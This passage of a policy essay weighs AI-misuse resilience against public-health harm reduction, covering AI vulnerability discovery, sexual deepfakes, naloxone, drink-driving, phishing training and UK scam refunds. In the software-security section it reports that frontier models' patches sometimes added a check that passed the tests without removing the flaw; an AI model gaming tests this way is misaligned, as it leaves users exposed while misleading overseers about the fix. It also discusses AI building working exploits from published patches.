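The strongest objection to optimism about resilience is that defence needs many people to act, while an attack may need only one. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy supports this objection. They think AI will change the labour market slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools, and they point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through that process, whereas a hospital that wants to defend itself does. They also admit that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the American federal government does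 not do well. They count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody still has to pay for it.

### A test: software flaws found by AI

Software security is probably the best test of the buffer so far, because some defenders had the stronger tool first and a good fix removes the weakness completely. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The model can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues 2026) describes this limited release as a head start for defenders, which ended once models such as GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August, so the head start lasted roughly four months.

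Others thought the restriction held for less time. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep the capability from attackers.

Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain, and publishes running totals for this work. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), except for the candidates, which come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (2026).

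| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while the number of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. (Some reports need no patch, because they are false alarms or concern code that an attacker can't normally reach.)

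*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower number. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, the public register of individual findings, and 4,866 flaws that maintainers had been told about but had not fixed. About 4% of reported flaws have therefore been fixed according to the ledger, compared with 12% according to the dashboard. In two months, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes.

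Garrity is less convincing on duplicates. VulnCheck takes the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same bugs first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The public totals also leave out part of the benefit, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use the model on their own products and patch them quietly, as the German news site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026).

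The main shortage is of people. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic has since sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who agreed to take them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had looked at 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, Poireault writes.

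AI could in principle write the patches too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to fix six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else. The models rarely succeeded. They often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six flaws is a small sample, the researchers chose difficult ones, and newer models may do better.

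Even a good patch protects only the people who install it, and until they do, it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI tested this with security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the change starts in 2027 and was made because other people with AI tools are now more likely to find the same flaw. A shorter deadline makes sense for a flaw that attackers are about to find anyway,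 but it doesn't help a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read.

The early access was still worthwhile. If attackers had got the same capability in April, most of the 629 patched flaws would have been open to them. VulnCheck has found that attackers exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This could mean that defenders acted quickly or that the flaws were not very useful. At the pace of this summer and autumn, one more month of delay would have meant about 100 more patches. Paying more people to review and fix flaws might well have achieved more than the extra month.

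### Image generation

For image generation, the comparable date is August 2022, when Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a capable image generator that runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Users soon adapted it to make sexual images. The buffer for sexual deepfakes is therefore largely over, and institutions made little use of it. The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect three years and nine months after the release, and the cyberbullying curriculum in Thibodaux was older than Stable Diffusion.

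More time would have helped schools and lawmakers, but they couldn't have removed the vulnerability the way a maintainer removes a flaw from a program. Girls have no reliable way to alter their photos so that a model can't make fake nudes from them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case against extraordinary intervention is weaker for sexual deepfakes than for hacking. The harm is already demonstrated, nudification tools have few good uses, and a state legislature can ban them through the ordinary process, as Minnesota's did. Their practical objection still applies, because no ban can take away a capability that people already have on their own computers. But a ban can make the easy-to-use tools harder to find and pay for.

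## What does public health evidence show about reducing harm without stopping the practice?

Image generators are already on people's own computers, so what matters is how much damage a society can prevent while the misuse continues. Drug policy has the longest record of trying something similar. *Harm reduction* is the public health approach of lowering the damage a risky practice does without requiring anyone to stop. Health services give people clean needles, prescribe a safer opioid in place of heroin, teach drug users to reverse each other's overdoses, and run rooms where nurses supervise people as they inject.

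These measures act at different steps of Bernardi and colleagues' causal chain. Prescribed opioids are mostly avoidance, because people who take them inject less. Clean needles are defence, because people still inject but are less likely to get infected. Reversing an overdose is remedy, because it limits the harm after the overdose has begun.

### Clean needles and prescribed opioids

HIV and hepatitis C both spread through shared needles. *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (Aspinall and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 studies of HIV. *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (Platt, Minozzi and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 28 studies of hepatitis C for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. A ratio of 0.5 in the table means people who got the help caught the virus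 at half the rate of people who didn't. The last column gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | Virus | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle programmes, all 12 studies | HIV | 0.66 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Needle programmes, six better studies | HIV | 0.42 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Needle programmes with high coverage, all regions | Hepatitis C | 0.79 | 0.39 to 1.61 |
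| Needle programmes with high coverage, Europe only | Hepatitis C | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.62 |
| Prescribed opioids | Hepatitis C | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| Prescribed opioids and needle programmes together | Hepatitis C | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.89 |

The result for prescribed opioids is the most consistent, with 12 studies finding effects in the same direction. The overall result for needle programmes alone is compatible with anything from a 61% fall to a 61% rise in hepatitis C.

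The difference between regions may partly reflect how researchers measured coverage. According to LSHTM's *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, European studies tended to count people who had a sterile syringe for every injection. North American studies often counted how regularly someone visited the programme, but a person who visits every week may still run out of syringes between visits.

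A syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV, which *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence* cites as one reason why only HIV declined among drug users in the Vietnamese city of Hai Phong. An incomplete defence can contain a threat whose attempts usually fail, but it is much less effective when most attempts succeed.

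None of the hepatitis C evidence comes from randomised trials, and Platt and colleagues judged 24 of the 28 studies to be at serious or critical risk of bias. People who use needle programmes may be the ones who inject most, which would hide a benefit, or the most careful, which would exaggerate it. Aspinall and colleagues add that other services probably contributed to the fall in HIV. The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA) nonetheless rates the programmes "beneficial" in *Needle and syringe programmes (NSP) to reduce HIV transmission*.

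Evidence on behaviour supports the explanation that people share needles less when they have clean ones. Between 2012 and 2015, Kenya's needle programmes went from reaching no one to reaching more than 80% of the drug users surveyed. *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* reports surveys of 4,897 people, in which those who had used a needle programme in the past year had about 70% lower odds of having shared a syringe at their last injection. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have given the answers they thought interviewers wanted.

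### Naloxone

An opioid overdose kills by stopping breathing, and naloxone can restart it if given in time. From 2006, health agencies in Massachusetts trained drug users, their friends and relatives, and social service staff to recognise an overdose and give naloxone through the nose. In *Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution*, Walley, Xuan and colleagues (2013) followed 19 badly affected cities and towns from 2002 to 2009. They compared opioid death rates across places and years with many, few or no trainees.

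The death rate was 27% lower with 1 to 100 trainees per 100,000 residents than with none, and 46% lower with more than 100. The 2,912 people trained in these places reported 327 rescues. Drug users carried out 87% of them, usually for a friend.

More training was associated with fewer deaths, consistent with the training working. The pattern also held when Walley and colleagues measured overdose deaths against cancer deaths, so a general improvement in health care probably doesn't explain it. But all 19 places had the programme by 2008, so by the end there were no places without it for comparison. When the researchers divided places at the median level of enrolment, the result for the high group was no longer statistically significant. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, a later study of all 351 municipalities in the state, strengthens the case.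 Death rates fell over time where pharmacies began dispensing naloxone under a standing order, compared with places where they did not.

*Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.3% of people survived when someone from a programme for drug users gave them naloxone, compared with 92.4% when police did. These figures don't show the share of lives that naloxone saved, because many people survive an overdose without it and the review has no comparison group of people who went without. Many programmes also learned of a rescue only when somebody came back for a refill, and someone whose friend died may be less likely to return. In those studies, the typical programme had follow-up data on only about a tenth of its participants.

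### Supervised injection

Vancouver opened North America's first legal supervised injection site in September 2003. Users bring their own drugs, and staff give oxygen or naloxone if someone overdoses. Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction in overdose mortality*, used coroners' files to locate every fatal overdose in the city from 2001 to 2005. After the site opened, the death rate within 500 metres of it fell by 35%, from 253.8 to 165.1 per 100,000 person-years, compared with a 9.3% fall in the rest of the city. The researchers chose the 500-metre boundary in advance because more than 70% of the site's daily users lived inside it.

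The estimate rests on few deaths, 56 near the site before it opened and 33 afterwards, and the confidence interval for the fall runs from zero to 58%. The size of the fall is also puzzling. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, cite an estimate that only 5% of injections in the neighbourhood were supervised in those years. If those injections were as dangerous as the rest, preventing every death among them would reduce the total by about 5%. Earlier research found that the site attracted people at higher risk of overdose, and staff may have taught them habits that protected them elsewhere. An unrelated change in the neighbourhood may also have contributed to the fall.

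Garipy and colleagues reviewed six Canadian studies of supervised consumption sites from the years after fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, spread through the drug supply. The two studies with the best controls found no significant effect on deaths across British Columbia or Ontario. Some local results were favourable, such as in Edmonton, which had about six fewer deaths a month after its sites opened, but Lethbridge and Red Deer showed no change. Garipy and colleagues suggest that low coverage may explain the provincial results, since sites in Ontario supervise less than 1% of the drug use that could lead to an overdose. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 with no reported deaths on the premises, but most people who die of an overdose are at home and alone.

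*The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* rates the evidence on overdose prevention centres as low or very low in certainty. It reports that deaths near the older site in Sydney fell from four a month to one, but Garipy and colleagues report no change there. Europe, Canada and Australia have more than 200 such sites, while the United States has only three that are publicly recognised, according to *Overdose Prevention Centers and Neighborhood Commercial Activity in New York City*, a 2026 paper.

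The effect of a harm reduction measure on a whole population is roughly its effect on each person it reaches, multiplied by the share of people it reaches. The same applies to help for victims of AI misuse, so excellent counselling for girls who report a sexual deepfake will barely change the total harm if most girls who are targeted never report it.

### Does protection make people take more risks?

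*Risk compensation* is when people take more risks because a safety measure has reduced the harm they expect. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that seatbelts would save fewer lives than engineers expected because drivers who felt safer would drive less carefully.

The number of overdose deaths is the number of overdoses multiplied by the chance that an overdose is fatal. If naloxone reduces that chance by a fraction s, deaths stay the same when overdoses rise by a fraction s/(1 − s). For example, a 25% rise in overdoses would cancel a 20% fall in the chance of dying, and if naloxone caused a larger rise, it would increase deaths.

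Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, argued that wider access to naloxone may have encouraged riskier opioid use. American states passed laws to widen access at different times, so they could compare cities before and after each law with cities elsewhere. They found 15% more opioid-related emergency visits, 30% more opioid-related theft and no fall in deaths on average. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14%. Deaths from suicide, heart disease and car accidents, which naloxone laws should not affect, showed no similar change.

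They also had good reasons to expect such an effect. People who use addictive substances do respond to costs: higher alcohol taxes reduce drinking, for instance. After better HIV drugs arrived, according to research they cite, treated patients had more than twice as many sexual partners as they would have had otherwise, and new infections rose. Car insurance seems to have increased traffic deaths. (Their literature is less helpful to them on Peltzman's own example, where later work found that risk compensation was small compared with the lives that seatbelts saved.)

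Emergency visits are a poor measure of reckless drug use, though. Critics told Greene, who covered the dispute for a magazine for emergency doctors, that people who receive naloxone are supposed to go to hospital afterwards, and that emergency visits rose anyway as more people got public health insurance. Naloxone also keeps people alive who may go on using drugs, so a survivor's later overdose is a sign that the antidote worked. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that they could not separate this effect from risk compensation.

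Critics also pointed out that passing a law doesn't ensure that people have naloxone. The health economist Richard Frank and his colleagues looked at naloxone sales instead and found that more naloxone led to fewer deaths, according to VICE News. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) studied the laws in *With a Little Help from My Friends* and found 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths, with no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

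The period studied may explain part of this conflict. Rees and colleagues' data end in 2014, just before most of the rise in fentanyl deaths. A *Mini-review* of harm reduction among people who deliberately use fentanyl lists two studies that found fewer deaths before 2014 and three that found no difference once they included 2015 or 2016. Fentanyl may have cancelled out the laws' benefit, since a person may need several doses of naloxone to survive a fentanyl overdose.

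The most damaging reply to Doleac and Mukherjee is a replication by Alexeev (2026), which found that they had the wrong dates for some naloxone laws, used Google search data of unverifiable origin and made errors in statistical inference. After correcting these problems, he found that the laws had no effect on emergency admissions for opioids. *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, adds that the hospital data for 15 states were missing some quarters. Alexeev's result removes the main evidence that the laws led to riskier drug use, but finding no effect on admissions doesn't show that the laws reduced deaths.

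Naloxone is also unlikely to make people reckless, because it puts dependent users into immediate withdrawal and nobody can give it to themselves once unconscious. In interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people who had received naloxone said they would go to great lengths to avoid the experience. Every participant denied taking more risks because it was available, though some suspected others of doing so. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* likewise attributes the lack of clear evidence for risk compensation to users' fear of withdrawal.

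Doleac and Mukherjee had softened their conclusion even before the replication appeared. Their 2022 paper, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, said that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" but may do little about the total number of deaths without other efforts. Their earlier finding that deaths rose more where drug treatment was scarce was consistent with this. The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn’t Save Lives?* argues that a doctor facing an unconscious patient has a duty to save him whatever the effect on other people's incentives. That effect could still matter to a legislature.

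So risk compensation is real in some fields, and one has to measure it in each. For naloxone it is probably small.

### Taking away the means

Restriction has had some successes in public health, and the best known was largely accidental. People in Britain used to cook and heat their homes with coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and early 1970s, the industry switched to cheaper gas that contained almost none. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) found that suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of these deaths in 1963 and hardly any in 1975. The total fell even though other methods became somewhat more common and suicide was rising in most of Europe.

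A much milder restriction also seems to have worked. In 1998, the British government limited the number of paracetamol tablets that a shop could sell in one pack, though people could still buy more at another shop. *Long Term Effect of Reduced Pack Sizes of Paracetamol* (Hawton et al., 2013) estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning over the next 11 years were 43% below the earlier trend, or 765 fewer deaths. Deaths were already changing before the law, so the estimate depends on how that trend is extended.

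Such measures work because many suicidal crises pass. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, many of them decades later. People in a crisis often don't look for another method, and they may never do so if the crisis passes.

The reformulation of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, is the main counterexample. People misused the original tablets by crushing them to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, the manufacturer replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the following month, and climbed fastest where heroin and prescription opioids had already been easy to get. They estimated that each death the new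 tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

The two outcomes differ mainly because people dependent on opioids need a substitute every day, and heroin was cheap and easy to get. Heroin was also more dangerous than the tablets it replaced, because buyers could not know the dose. A restriction can therefore fail even if only some users switch, as long as the alternative is harmful enough. If half of users switch to something twice as harmful and the other half stop, the total harm is unchanged.

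But a restriction can reduce use even among people who are dependent. Doleac and Mukherjee's working paper cites a study of a sudden heroin shortage in Australia, which raised the price and led to a lasting fall in consumption among existing users. The shortage affected all heroin, while the OxyContin change affected one brand of one opioid. This supports judging a restriction by its effect across a whole class of interchangeable products, as with nudification apps.

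Even a successful restriction can cause harm. American states set up databases that let doctors see which patients are collecting opioids from several prescribers. One study in the same paper's literature review found that these databases reduced overdose deaths but also left some people in pain without the drugs they needed. On a rough calculation, the losses equalled the gains, which would be a product of about 1 in Anderljung and Hazell's formula.

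Someone who makes a sexual deepfake resembles both groups in some ways. A 13-year-old who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate may be acting on a whim that would pass if the first app he tried were gone, and he has no physical need to keep looking. But he may be able to find another app with a single search.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Someone who injects heroin is the person most likely to die of it and usually wants to live, so she accepts clean needles and her friend learns to use naloxone. Harm reduction for drugs relies on this cooperation. A boy who uses AI to make a nude picture of a classmate suffers none of the injury he causes, so he has no comparable reason to do it in a less harmful way. The work of protection falls on the girl, who took no risk, and on her family and school.

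The moral case is different as well. Many people accept harm reduction partly because they think adults may decide what to do with their own bodies. Doleac and Mukherjee mention this view, and they treat crimes against other people as a clearer reason for the government to intervene. Nobody can accept the risk of a sexual deepfake on a classmate's behalf. A policy that tolerates drug use mostly lets people endanger themselves, whereas a policy that tolerated sexual deepfakes would let boys wrong other people. (The line isn't perfectly clean, since drug users can infect their partners, and needle programmes protect those partners too.)

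This difference weakens the risk compensation objection to helping victims. The objection applies only when the person protected is also the one who chooses the risk. If a school learns to look after victims well, the boy's own risk doesn't fall, because he never bore the harm. He might become bolder if he came to believe that victims no longer mind, so a school that helps them should still treat what he did as serious. The girl might post more photographs of herself, but she would be regaining a freedom she had lost.

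### Drink-driving

Drink-driving is a closer parallel because drunk drivers endanger other people. They also endanger themselves, which gives them a motive for restraint that deepfake makers lack. Governments left cars and alcohol on sale and tried to stop people from driving drunk. Road safety agencies don't teach people to drive drunk more safely, but seatbelts and airbags do protect the people a drunk driver hits.

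Information campaigns helped a little. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving and Alcohol-Involved Crashes* (Elder et al., 2004) found a median fall of 13% in alcohol-related crashes. The campaigns were well planned, reached large audiences and ran alongside other drink-driving measures, such as police enforcement. The result is therefore weak evidence of what advertising can do where nobody expects to be caught.

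New South Wales introduced random breath testing in December 1982, giving police the power to stop and test any driver without suspicion. In the first year, they carried out about one test for every three licensed drivers, with heavy publicity. Henstridge, Homel and Mackay (1997), in *The Long-Term Effects of Random Breath Testing in Four Australian States*, found large and lasting falls in serious crashes there. They estimated that random testing reduced fatal crashes in Queensland by 35%, compared with 15% for an earlier programme in which police tested drivers more selectively. The comparison isn't an experiment, but both programmes ran in the same state under similar drinking laws.

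Penalties deter people only while the threat of being caught stays credible. Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit and roadside breath tests for drivers in 1967. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that serious crashes during drinking hours fell steeply at first, then gradually rose again as drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone. Sexual deepfakes are even harder to deter, because a boy can make one in his bedroom, whereas a driver has to use public roads, where police can stop him.

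An ignition interlock is a breathalyser wired to a car so that the engine won't start if the driver has been drinking. Courts usually order one after a conviction. This restriction is unusually well targeted because it doesn't affect anyone else's car. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder et al., 2011) found that a typical programme reduced re-arrests for drink-driving by 67% while the device was in the car. The device didn't change what these drivers were willing to do, since after its removal they offended about as often as drivers who had never had one.

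Interlocks can still reduce deaths across a whole population if enough offenders have them. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016), in *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States*, found 15% fewer alcohol-involved crash deaths in states that required interlocks after every drink-driving conviction than in states with weaker rules. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to bar known offenders from image tools, but they could open a new account or use someone else's more easily than a convicted driver can find another car.

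Whether norms changed before or after enforcement depends on the country. In Britain, the law came first. In 1979, 12 years after Britain introduced the breath test, about half of male drivers still admitted to driving after drinking every week, according to Department for Transport figures published for the fiftieth anniversary of its campaigns. By 2014, about nine in ten people said they would be ashamed to be caught. Drink-drive deaths fell from 1,640 in 1979 to 230 in 2012. Safer cars and roads explain some of this, but drink-driving's share of all road deaths also fell, from about a quarter to about an eighth.

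In the United States, public anger came before many of the laws. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, and the group lobbied for tougher penalties and a higher drinking age. In New South Wales, enforcement probably helped change the norm. Ross Homel, who studied random breath testing there, argued that it gave drinkers an excuse their friends would accept, because a man who might have been mocked for worrying about safety could say he was worried about the police.

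None of these countries shows what persuasion achieves without enforcement, because campaigns, laws and changes in attitude overlapped for decades. But Britain shows that a law can reduce deaths well before most people change their habits, which may take another generation. A student who is 13 now will have left school long before such a slow change could protect her.

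## Does knowing about fakes protect people from fraud and political deception?

Knowing about voice clones might protect someone from a scammer who uses one, because the scam works only if the victim believes it. A fake recording meant to turn voters against a candidate also works only if they believe it. Knowing that drunk drivers exist doesn't make anyone safe from them, because a crash doesn't depend on what the victim believes. If adaptation can replace restriction for any kind of misuse, it should be for misuses that depend on deception.

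### Why doubt also weakens true evidence

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate takes bribes, and then hears a recording of him taking one. If he were corrupt, there would be a 1 in 10 chance of such a recording coming out. If he were honest, somebody would have to fake it, and while fakes are rare the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. The recording is then 100 times as likely if he is corrupt, and she should raise her estimate to about 92%. If cheap AI tools raise the chance of a fake to 1 in 50, the recording is only five times as likely, and her estimate should rise to only about 36%. (These numbers are invented. The method is to multiply the odds she started with, 1 to 9, by 100 or by 5.)

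She is now much harder to fool, but also harder to convince with a genuine recording, because she can't tell it from a fake. To tell them apart better, she needs other evidence that is easier to produce for a genuine recording than for a fake, such as the word of someone who was in the room.

Misplaced doubt usually does little harm in the case of fraud. A mother who doubts a genuine call from her son can hang up and ring him back, losing only a minute. A voter can't check a recording of a politician this way, and if she wrongly dismisses it, he escapes the consequences of what he did.

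### Losses to AI-assisted fraud

The FBI's annual report on online crime gave AI its own section for the first time in the 2025 edition. The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, out of $20.877 billion lost to all online crime, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). About 70% of the AI losses came from investment scams, based on figures in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scammers also clone voices for calls that seem to come from a relative in trouble. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the AI total.

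AI accounted for about 4% of reported losses, but the FBI thinks the true share could be higher. Victims often can't tell whether a language model wrote the messages that fooled them, and those who never realise a voice was cloned won't mention it in a complaint.

### Asking people to be careful

According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI advises people to "Take a Beat", or pause to look for warning signs before they act. Another common suggestion is a family password that a caller must give before anyone sends money. A password is better than listening for odd pauses because it still works when the voice clone is perfect. But a mother has to remember to ask for it while someone who sounds like her son is begging for help.

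Employers rely heavily on phishing training, and the best evidence on it comes from a large hospital system in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The security team randomly divided the staff into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, people who clicked the link saw a training page, which offered either tips or an interactive exercise and was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

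Ho and colleagues tested staff with simulated phishing emails and found that the trained group's failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about a change to the holiday policy got 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of the staff had failed at least once. The researchers also found no sign that employees who had recently completed their mandatory annual training were harder to fool.

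Training that only slightly lowers the chance of clicking gives little protection, because an attacker often needs only one person to click. If an attacker emails 50 employees and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%.

The result was weak partly because few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than people who were given one and didn't finish it, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit from this kind of training and some signs of harm.

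Training probably protects people even less against AI-written emails. The hospital's emails weren't tailored to individuals, but a language model can write a different message for each nurse based on what she has posted online. If a better email can raise the failure rate by nearly 30 points, a training page that lowers it by less than two won't offset the increase.

Some workplace defences don't depend on anyone spotting a fake. A physical security key checks a website's address before it logs the user in, so it won't work on a copy of the employer's login page, however convincing the phishing email was. A call-back rule requires staff to confirm any unusual payment by calling a number already on file. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues.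 He had suspected the first message, but the call reassured him. A strict call-back rule would have protected the company even after he stopped being suspicious.

### Making banks pay

The largest test of an institutional defence against scams is in Britain, and covers *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a scammer persuades someone to transfer money to him. Because victims approve these payments themselves, they used to depend largely on their bank's goodwill to get the money back. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a bank that lets a scammer open an account now bears part of the cost. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, and can usually deduct up to £100 from a claim. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the refund limit was going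 to be £415,000 until parts of the banking industry objected.

The refund is a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, but it also gives the banks a reason to pay for better defences. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, describes one firm whose chief executive led a review after it saw how much it might owe. The firm built new detection models, began delaying risky payments, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

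The total value of scam payments sent through Britain's main instant payment system was about 21%, or £73 million, lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on international transfers | £21 million | £60 million |
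| Yearly losses on payments to crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

The share refunded is still well below 100%, mainly because the rule excludes some kinds of payment, such as those to crypto exchanges. For losses the rule covers, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts the share refunded in the first year at 88%.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms that stood to lose the most money under it improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, too large a gap to blame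 on bad luck.

The last two rows of the table suggest displacement. Losses on international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, after several stable years. If scammers moved all of that money abroad because of the rule, the net fall is only £34 million, less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that the rule costs firms in prevention and administration. Frontier Economics finds a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, but that figure doesn't subtract any displacement. It also leaves out the distress that people avoided and any growth in fraud that would have happened without the rule, so the true benefit could be higher. (Losses to crypto exchanges were already rising before the rule, and the £73 million estimate takes many of them into account.)

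Push payment losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to banks' figures reported by Payment Expert (2026). This seems to contradict the evaluation, but Frontier Economics explains that the banks' figures count a scam when the bank closes the claim, while the evaluation counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, which means many of the claims closed in 2025 were for scams that happened before the rule.

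That explanation is getting weaker. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses rose by another 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026. An investment scam reported in the spring of 2026, after an 18-month delay, would have taken place around the time the rule began or later. The rule may have slowed the growth of scams without reversing it, and the figures for 2027 should show whether that is right.

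UK Finance, which represents the banks, says that refunds help victims but don't stop fraud. It wants the regulator Ofcom to place tougher duties on social media companies. The banks would benefit from sharing the cost of refunds, but their argument has merit. Two thirds of push payment cases began online, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026), and a platform that carries a scammer's advertisement doesn't have to refund anyone under this rule.

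### Did refunds make customers careless?

Refunds are a fairer test of risk compensation than naloxone, because a refund has no unpleasant side effects. Customers who expect their money back have less reason to check whom they are paying. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the refund rule, says there is no evidence of the reckless behaviour some people predicted.

The evidence for that statement is weaker than it appears. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been too careless, but they told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove. They rejected another 0.5% as false claims by the customers themselves, and a few firms suspect there are more. In a survey from January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, so customers may still become less careful as more of them learn about it.

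### Media literacy, warnings and labels

The usual proposals for countering political fakes are to teach people to judge what they see, warn them about deepfakes, or label AI-made images. A good intervention should reduce belief in false material more than it reduces belief in true material.

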